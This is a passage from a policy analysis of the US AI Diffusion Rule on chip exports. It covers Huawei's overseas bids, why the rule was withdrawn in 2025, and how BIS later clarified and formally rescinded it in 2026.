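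Egypt was a more serious prospect. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, August 2026) described an offer of 2,008 chips, 1,408 of them for training models, with construction to take 12 months. If completed, the deal would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. The State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo.

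Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that Egypt then announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology. It is unclear whether Huawei's smaller bid still stands. The bid's 2,008 chips would equal about 1,000 H100s, at half an H100 each. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single Egyptian buyer could have imported that many H100s in a year without a licence, so the rule would not have pushed Egypt towards this Huawei offer.

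Malaysia came closer to choosing Huawei. In September 2026 it was considering the 910C for a 2-billion-ringgit ($494 million) programme to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). At $20,000 a chip, the whole budget would buy only about 25,000. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) notes that nothing had been signed, and that no foreign government had ever openly chosen Chinese AI processors over American ones.

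That article also reports that in 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. The protesters tended to leave out this deterrent. A second-tier buyer who turned to Huawei for lack of Nvidia chips would have risked legal trouble with Washington, and perhaps its remaining access to American technology.

Huawei was also considering Ascend chips for Latin America, its regional cloud chief said, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Huawei began selling overseas customers access to clusters of Ascend 950s through its cloud business, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). Huawei doesn't have to ship chips to customers when it sells access over the internet, but the service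 still uses chips that Chinese customers want.

Chinese cloud companies could not have solved this by putting Nvidia processors in foreign data centres, because the 2023 controls applied to those companies wherever they built.

### The comparison with 5G

Microsoft's Brad Smith compared the danger with Huawei's rise in 5G mobile networks. Huawei had won contracts in much of the world before Washington began pressing other governments to exclude it. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) similarly compares Huawei's small bid for AI data centers in Egypt to the company's earlier growth from an almost invisible supplier into the largest maker of network equipment.

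The comparison is a useful warning about timing. Early contracts give a supplier local engineers, reference customers and contacts in ministries, and a rival government that notices late may have to pay to reverse the contracts. Britain, for example, decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave operators until the end of 2027 to do it.

But Huawei's position was much weaker in AI chips than it had been in network equipment. It had made network equipment in large quantities, at attractive prices and with performance that operators found competitive. No large American company offered a complete alternative, so Washington had to recommend European and South Korean suppliers. In AI chips, the dominant supplier was American, and Huawei was short of both chips and good software.

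Dependence on a supplier also works differently for AI chips than for telecoms equipment. A mobile operator may keep its equipment for a decade and prefer compatible equipment when it upgrades. A data centre replaces its AI chips much sooner, which gives it regular chances to change supplier. Customers stay with a chip supplier mostly because of the software they have written and the skills of their engineers. So far this has helped Nvidia, and it is one reason Huawei has struggled to win customers from it.

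Chinese companies' existing business abroad does not suggest that they would quickly lock in whole countries either. The Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence*, an undated survey of the Middle East and North Africa, lists 15 groups of data centres run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and four run by Alibaba and Huawei. Lee found dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many of them for surveillance or smart cities. The largest agreement with a disclosed value was worth $206 million.

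### Buyers who plan beyond 2027

Critics of the rule had a good answer to the point about Huawei's limited output. Governments plan years ahead, so a buyer that had lost confidence in American supply might start preparing to switch to an alternative before it was ready.

Production forecasts give this warning some support, but only toward 2030. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million, more than half of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If Chinese demand did not absorb all of those chips, Huawei could export enough to matter to India or Malaysia.

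The danger therefore depended on how long the caps lasted. If Washington had let them expire after 2027, they would have ended before Huawei could supply many foreign buyers, but renewing them into the 2030s would have made the warning much more serious. Because there were no official figures beyond 2027, a cautious buyer might have assumed the caps would continue.

Buyers also had alternatives other than China. Brookings expected Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE to invest in supply chains outside American jurisdiction. CSIS suggested that several second-tier countries might together build less advanced technology that was good enough for their needs, and gradually move out of American control. That would have been difficult, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American technology. But the prediction does not depend on Huawei having chips to spare, so it is harder to refute with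 production figures.

### Chinese models on American chips

China can also gain influence through open-weight models, which anyone can download, so customs controls and production shortages can't stop them from spreading. A company in Jakarta, for example, can run a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips without buying anything from Huawei.

CSIS thought the rule might speed up buyers' turn to China. The rule's controls on model weights exempted published models, so a country that feared losing access to American technology had a reason to favour models it could download and keep. Chinese developers published the most models of this kind, so they might have gained users.

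This weakens the defenders' reply, but it does not support the claim that lifting the caps would keep China out. A country with more Nvidia chips can run more Chinese models on them. American companies would have to compete with those models on quality and price, and publish some models of their own.

Chinese models and chips could later increase demand for each other. If Chinese developers optimize their models for Huawei's Ascend chips, foreign users who already rely on those models may find the chips easier to adopt. DeepSeek's plans for Inner Mongolia suggest a move in this direction, though most foreign buyers could adopt the chips only if Huawei had enough to sell.

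### A prediction nobody tested

BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody can know how many buyers would have switched. The four months between the rule's release and its withdrawal were too short to tell, because most companies expected the new administration to change it. No Huawei exports have been confirmed since then, but this does not refute the warning, since most buyers could again get Nvidia's chips freely.

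The closest thing to a test of this warning took place in the Gulf, where buyers already needed American licences. Fortune recounts that G42 agreed to drop Huawei for the Microsoft deal. The Emirati government bargained for more American chips. This suggests that buyers facing limits try hard to get them lifted before turning to a weaker supplier. But the Emiratis had unusual amounts of money to bargain with and good reason to expect Washington to agree. A poorer country facing a fixed cap might have behaved differently.

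China's market shows what can happen when restrictions last longer. Nvidia had 66% of the market for AI processors there in 2024, and analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expected that to fall to about 8% in the coming years. By autumn 2026 Xu was saying that Ascend outsold Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia and its allies can fairly cite this as a case of restrictions helping a rival, but Beijing also pushed companies to buy domestic chips, and China had a large chip industry to build on. Poland, Israel and Malaysia had no such policy or industry, and even Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's chips for training when they could get them.

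Malaysia's interest in Huawei is harder to interpret because it arose in September 2026, when Malaysian buyers faced no American cap and needed no American licence for Nvidia's chips. A shortage caused by the rule therefore cannot explain it, although worry about future restrictions might. Malaysia seems not to have announced a decision since. BIS now requires licences for advanced American chips there, so a decision to buy from Huawei would support the protesters' warning more strongly than it would have in September.

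## How far the protests brought about the withdrawal

The Trump administration stopped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. Most of the companies and governments that had objected since January were delighted, and several claimed credit. But the new officials had their own reasons to dislike a regulation that Biden's team had issued a week before leaving office. They were also preparing trade negotiations and a presidential visit to the Gulf.

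### From review to repeal

On 20 January, his first day in office, President Trump signed a trade policy memorandum ordering the State and Commerce Departments to review the export control system and report by 1 April. The memorandum did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule. The departments were to look for ways to preserve America's technological lead and close loopholes that helped strategic rivals, so the review could easily have led to tighter chip controls.

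For about two months, officials seemed to be planning to revise the rule. In February one of them told Axios that Washington could not start making exceptions, even for Israel. In March Poland's deputy digital minister saw a "big chance" of promotion to the first tier, which depended on the tiers surviving. Officials had been saying for months that they wanted the rule to be "stronger but simpler", according to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2025). BIS did not have a confirmed head until the Senate approved Jeffrey Kessler in mid-March.

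Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at a conference that month that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. In early April, Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, then suspended many of them for 90 days to leave time for negotiations with individual countries.

On 11 April seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May. The Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reproduces their letter. The senators called the rule a "rushed midnight rule", complained that Israel had been "inexplicably excluded" from the top tier, and warned that second-tier buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology outside American control. They also wrote that only first-tier countries would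 have access to American technology, but then described the limits under which second-tier countries could buy it.

The first clear report of a plan to drop the tiers came on 29 April, when three sources told Reuters that officials were considering a worldwide licensing system with agreements between governments. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, confirmed that "some voices" wanted to eliminate the tiers but called it a work in progress. A day later, two Republican members of the House, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule or fundamentally restructure it. Their letter (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025) mentioned the NATO and EU members in the second tier and repeated the comparison with 5G networks that Microsoft's Brad Smith had made in February.

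BIS confirmed on 7 May that it would rescind the rule and replace it with something much simpler, Export Compliance Daily reported in *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The headline of Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) gave the date as 8 May, but BIS did not publish its announcement until 13 May. Meanwhile David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the AI diffusion rule must go", as quoted in Klimasinska's *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says* (2025). On the day of the announcement, he told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology all over the world, Reuters reported.

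The administration therefore moved from repairing the tiers to scrapping them sometime between mid-March and late April. Any explanation of the withdrawal has to cover both that change and the May announcement.

### The official reasons and the protesters' words

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons for the withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Its spokesperson had already given another on 7 May. All four resemble points that protesters had made earlier.

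| What BIS said | Who had made a similar complaint |
|---|---|
| The rule would have "stifled American innovation" | The seven senators warned of damage to "American innovation and competitiveness"; the two House members wrote that it would curtail semiconductor innovation |
| It would have imposed "burdensome new regulatory requirements" | Google objected in March to "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies; the senators wrote of "burdensome constraints" |
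| It would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" | Poland and the European Commission protested against unequal treatment; Microsoft asked for the abolition of the second tier |
| It was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" | Oracle mocked its length and its new acronyms; the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked for a simpler rule |

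The second reason is closest to the protests in wording, but almost every company calls almost every regulation a "burden". The third is stronger evidence of the protests' influence. In January BIS had defended the tiers as a security judgement, but in May it described them as an insult to other countries, which was how the Polish government had seen them. "Downgrading" was a fair description for Poland, Switzerland and India, which already belonged to an older group of favoured trading partners. "Dozens" was an understatement, since the second tier had about 150 members.

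Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle, the SIA and both groups in Congress had warned that the caps would drive buyers to China, but BIS did not give this as a reason for dropping them. On the same day, it warned buyers about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS was trying to discourage the switch to Chinese suppliers directly, whether or not it believed that the caps would have caused one. It also did not mention the lack of prior consultation, a criticism that would have applied to its own press release, on which it had consulted nobody.

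The announcement's similar wording shows that officials had heard the complaints, but it is weak evidence that the complaints changed their minds. An agency reversing a policy looks for reasons the public will accept, and by May the protesters had supplied many. Law firms have read the announcement differently. O'Melveny took industry and diplomatic concerns to be the reasons for the withdrawal, while Morrison Foerster wrote only that BIS acted "amid protests".

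### What the protesters asked for and what they got

If protest had driven the decision, one might expect those who protested hardest to have gained the most.

| Who | Main request | Result in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | First-tier status | No caps, but no promotion either |
| European Commission | The same treatment for all 27 members | Granted in effect |
| Switzerland | Full access to chips | Granted |
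| Israel | An exemption | No caps and no conditions |
| India | A higher cap and less paperwork | More than it had asked for |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Far more chips | Separate agreements; the 2023 licence requirement stayed |
| Nvidia | A return to the first Trump administration's policies | No caps; the controls on China stayed |
| Oracle | Withdrawal, then a proposed rule and consultation | Withdrawal only |
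| Microsoft | No caps, but security standards and money for enforcement | No caps and no standards |
| SIA | A simpler rule based on market data | Withdrawal only |
| Seven senators | Withdrawal and an alternative before 15 May | Withdrawal only |
| Anthropic | Stronger tiers and a lower limit on small orders | Neither |

Countries that protested harder did not get better access. Poland protested for four months at every level of its government, India mostly worked in private, and Portugal said very little, but all three got the same unlimited access. BIS removed the caps for everyone at once, so what a country gained is not evidence of its influence.

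The protesters who sought something other than repeal got less of what they asked for. Microsoft, Oracle, the SIA and the senators all wanted a replacement rule. The administration withdrew the existing rule, and BIS promised a new one without giving a date.

### Company lobbying

No public records seem to show officials copying a company's proposal or changing course after a meeting, either of which would be good evidence that lobbying influenced the withdrawal. The Carnegie Endowment wrote on 8 May that the administration was under pressure "especially from U.S. companies eager to open up foreign markets", and Axios called the repeal a win for chipmakers. These are informed judgements, but the fact that companies benefited from the repeal does not prove that they brought it about.

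Some details suggest that corporate influence does not fully explain the withdrawal. In April officials were considering a worldwide licence requirement, which Nvidia had opposed in January. One source told Reuters that they might also reduce the exception for small orders from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Anthropic asked for a lower limit that same week, which no chipmaker would have wanted. The administration had also just restricted Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China. Oracle's Ken Glueck, perhaps the rule's most persistent critic, told Reuters that he did not know what the administration was planning.

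Jensen Huang appeared beside Trump at the White House on 30 April, a day after Reuters reported the plan to drop the tiers, so his appearance cannot have started the change. Brad Smith made his best-known remark on 8 May, a day after BIS confirmed the repeal. He told senators that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that "they couldn't necessarily count on us", according to Value The Markets' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

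The companies' earlier campaign could still have mattered through Congress. The senators' letter contains most of the industry's arguments: the burden on companies, the availability of Chinese substitutes, and the risk that excluded countries would build their own technology. It arrived as the administration was shifting from revising the rule to repealing it. Seven senators from the president's own party are harder to ignore than a trade association, so if lobbying influenced the decision, it most likely did so through their letter. But there is no public sign that Lutnick acted because of it.

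### Foreign protest

Foreign influence might be evident if an official had named a country's complaint as a reason for the repeal, or if one government had received a concession before the general repeal. The official announcement comes close to the first, but it names no country. A National Security Council spokesman did say that Karol Nawrocki, then a candidate for the Polish presidency, had conveyed the urgency of repeal. But Nawrocki met Trump at the start of May, after newspapers had already reported the plan to drop the tiers.

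The Trump administration made no early concessions. Netanyahu asked Lutnick in person for a waiver for Israel on 7 February and did not get one, even though the administration was friendly to Israel. A letter from the Polish digital ministry is therefore unlikely to have achieved more.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that diplomatic concerns seemed to have played an important role in the withdrawal. It cited BIS's own wording and reports, published the same day, that Washington was negotiating large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This is evidence of diplomatic bargaining rather than protest, as the two Gulf governments had not publicly objected to their tier.

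The tariffs are another reason for doubt, since an administration anxious about offending dozens of partners would hardly have imposed tariffs on nearly all of them five weeks earlier. Foreign complaints probably helped more indirectly, by giving American critics examples to support their arguments about American business. The senators cited Israel, the House members cited NATO allies, and Smith cited nine countries where American companies had data centres.

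### Officials who disliked the rule anyway

Sacks is the official most likely to have opposed the rule independently of the protests, but showing that he did would require a statement from before the campaign began or an account of the internal debate. His best-documented attacks on the rule date from May, after BIS had confirmed the repeal. They show that he opposed it, but not when he took that position or whom he persuaded.

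Sacks's later remarks at least explain why he would have opposed the caps without any prompting. In July 2025 he called stories of chip smuggling overblown (The National, 2025). He said people imagined chips as "diamonds in a briefcase", when they were large computers that inspectors could count. Someone who believes this and wants American technology to spread as widely as possible would see little need for country quotas. Nvidia had made much the same point about size and weight in its quarrel with Anthropic, so Sacks may have taken it from the industry, or simply agreed with it.

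Party loyalty alone does not explain the withdrawal. New administrations often discard rules issued in their predecessors' final days, and Kessler's statement in the announcement rejected Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". But the Trump administration kept Biden's chip controls of 2022 and 2023, and tightened those on China, so it must have had some further objection to the caps.

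The Carnegie Endowment wrote that several factions were competing inside the administration, which fits the mixed signals of the spring and Ross's remark about "voices". The outcome was therefore open, and outside pressure tends to matter most when officials disagree.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

The evidence for this motive is unusually direct. Lutnick stated it in March, and one of the sources told Reuters that agreements with individual governments would fit Trump's trade strategy and make chips more useful as leverage. Washington then included chips in its agreements with the Gulf states in May and with the EU in August, which is consistent with this motive.

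However, repeal gave away most of Washington's leverage, because Washington can bargain with chips only if it can refuse to supply them. The plan Reuters described would have kept a worldwide licence requirement and offered relief country by country. BIS instead announced a repeal on 13 May that let Poland, Israel and India buy freely without conceding anything. According to CSET, the earlier controls still covered more than 40 countries, including the Gulf monarchies. Washington kept much of its leverage only over those countries.

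The bargaining motive explains why officials disliked the tiers, because buyers could see from a published quota what they could get without a deal, but it doesn't explain why officials then left most of the world with no restriction. Either they expected to issue the replacement soon, or the faction that wanted to promote exports had won for the time being.

### The Gulf visit

Trump's arrival in Riyadh coincided with the announcement, and Sacks used the occasion to publicise it. That week's agreements would also have conflicted with the caps. The UAE campus needed far more computing power than the country allocation allowed, and the American companies that were to run it would have hit the 7% limit. Officials negotiating the agreements in April must have known that the rule was an obstacle.

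The visit is therefore a plausible explanation for the repeal, but the evidence is circumstantial. A message or draft in which officials linked the repeal to the Gulf agreements would confirm it, but none has been published. The White House may have held back the announcement from 8 to 13 May for the trip, or the paperwork may just have been late.

The visit does not easily explain why BIS withdrew the whole rule. BIS could have satisfied Saudi Arabia and the UAE without also lifting the limits on buyers in countries such as Poland and Indonesia. The rule already allowed BIS to raise a country's limit by agreement, up to double, and BIS could have amended the rule to go further.

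### The compliance date

From 15 May, companies would have had to apply for licences, count chips against quotas and prepare for inspections. Repeal would have been more awkward once they had spent money on these steps. Both letters from Congress were written with that date in mind, and the official announcement mentions it in its second sentence.

The hasty form of the decision is good evidence that the deadline mattered. BIS had no replacement ready, so it issued a press release instead of a regulation. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May that BIS had since published a revised press release. Without a deadline, BIS would probably have waited until it could repeal the old rule and issue the new one together, as it tried to do for the next eighteen months.

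The industry's protests of December and January may have helped to persuade BIS to double the draft rule's 60-day compliance period before publication. If so, that may have been the most useful thing they did, though the industry did not notice it. Under the draft, companies would have had to comply from 16 March, about when the Senate confirmed Kessler and before the administration had decided anything. Trump's officials could have postponed the date, but they might also have let the rule take effect while they worked on improvements.

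### Those who wanted to keep the tiers

Hardly anyone defended the rule as BIS wrote it. The officials who drafted it were out of office, and its remaining supporters all wanted changes. Anthropic asked for a stronger version the same week Reuters reported that the tiers might be dropped.

The Carnegie Endowment made the fullest case for repair, on 8 May. Its analysts wanted to promote Israel and the whole of the EU, give India a higher cap, tell governments plainly that they could earn promotion, and abolish the 7% limit on American cloud companies while keeping the overall limit of 25%. They would have cut the small-order exception to about 300 H100s and then doubled it every year for three years:

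300 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,400

It would have been much stricter than the existing limit at first and looser by the end, to allow for better chips.

They argued that without tiers Washington would be playing "whack-a-mole". BIS had imposed controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS imposed controls there too, smugglers would move on, perhaps to India or Latin America. In November 2026 BIS named four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, which was close to the prediction, although it gave no evidence of smuggling in Brazil. They also warned that negotiating separate deals would overwhelm officials, which is consistent with the licensing delays that Indian buyers reported in 2026.

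These proposals would have resolved nearly all the foreign complaints and some of the industry's, but they came too late, a day after BIS announced its decision. BIS would also have needed to issue a new regulation within a week to adopt them, whereas it could repeal the rule with just a press release.

According to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Mike Rounds of the Senate Banking Committee also tried on 31 July 2025. They urged the administration to bring back the parts of the rule that discouraged companies from moving AI infrastructure abroad and prevented misuse of exported technology. But in a letter quoted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they too conceded that critics had "rightfully" called the rule complicated and burdensome.

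### How much the protests mattered

The compliance date best explains why BIS acted in mid-May without a replacement rule. The Gulf visit probably added urgency and determined where Sacks spoke. Officials seem to have chosen to repeal the rule rather than revise it because they thought quotas were a mistake or wanted to make deals without them.

The protests made it easier to withdraw the rule. By April, an official who wanted to scrap the tiers could cite opposition from the chip industry, the largest cloud companies, members of Congress from the president's party and many friendly governments, while officials who wanted to keep them had almost no supporters. Without the protests, Trump's officials would probably still have changed a rule that they associated with Biden. But they might well have just simplified it and moved a few favoured countries into a higher tier, as they seemed to be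 planning in February and March.

American companies and the Republicans who took up their case probably influenced the withdrawal more than foreign governments did. This judgment is based on timing and on who had access to decision-makers, rather than on any record of the decision, so a candid account by someone involved could prove it wrong.

### A gap for Chinese subsidiaries?

The May 2025 press release left the rule in the regulations. This created a problem that none of the protesters had sought, because it cast doubt on the November 2023 control requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was.

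BIS originally placed this control in a section of the regulations about forbidden users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the control for the most powerful chips into the section containing the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that exporters were then unsure whether BIS had also suspended the older control.

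On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Its author claimed that Chinese companies abroad now faced no restrictions on buying the best American chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the 2023 requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials spent the following week arguing among themselves about whether the loophole had ever existed. Tech Times says the loophole lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about twelve and a half months after the press release.

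Lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, considered the guidance a clarification, not a new restriction. Their argument is stronger, since the wording of the requirement stayed in the regulations throughout. The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the control only for the most powerful chips. If the guidance was a new restriction, then before it a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore absurdly needed permission to buy weaker chips but not Nvidia's best.

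Still, BIS was largely to blame for the confusion. In May 2025 it told its officials not to enforce the rule and made no exception for the older control that the rule contained. One more sentence of explanation would have prevented the misunderstanding, but BIS took more than a year to provide it.

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies bought in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports one unnamed source's guess of hundreds of thousands. This is poor evidence, but if the guess is right, even 100,000 chips would be at least twice what the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed a second-tier country over three years.

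BIS allowed data centres to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", but it was less lenient towards sellers. Under the 2023 version, an exporter broke the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer's parent was Chinese. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that under the new section BIS can penalise an exporter that did not know. BIS was therefore relying on a stricter provision from the AI Diffusion Rule, a year after announcing that it would not enforce that rule.

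### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the rule on remote access. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country allocations, the exception for small orders and the controls on model weights, and restored the 2023 licence requirements for the country groups they had covered. BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This is true of the caps, but less clearly true of the paragraph BIS had cited in May.

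The rescission settled the question of Chinese subsidiaries but raised one about renting out chips. BIS advised companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centre owners who rented chips to Chinese customers before November 2026 can cite that advice if BIS now argues that some of them needed a licence.

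Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. One is the licence exception for manufacturing, which lets companies export advanced chips without a licence while other firms make, package or store them. Without it, the new licence requirements could have slowed the supply chain. Malaysia, for example, packages and tests many of the world's chips, and BIS was not worried about processors passing through a factory in Penang on their way to Texas.

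The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which gives Washington authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Until January 2025, this version of the rule covered such chips only if they were going to certain countries or to companies whose parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination. Nvidia's processors are mostly made in Taiwan, so without this extension BIS would have had much less power over a shipment from Taiwan to Brazil or Singapore, and the new licence requirements for those countries would have been easy to avoid.

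The United States now has jurisdiction over a processor made in Taiwan and sold to a Polish university, although the sale needs no licence. The protesters had concentrated on the caps and said little about jurisdiction, which the January 2025 rule had extended just as widely. BIS kept that authority, and the commerce secretary can now add countries to the list of five without writing a new system of tiers.
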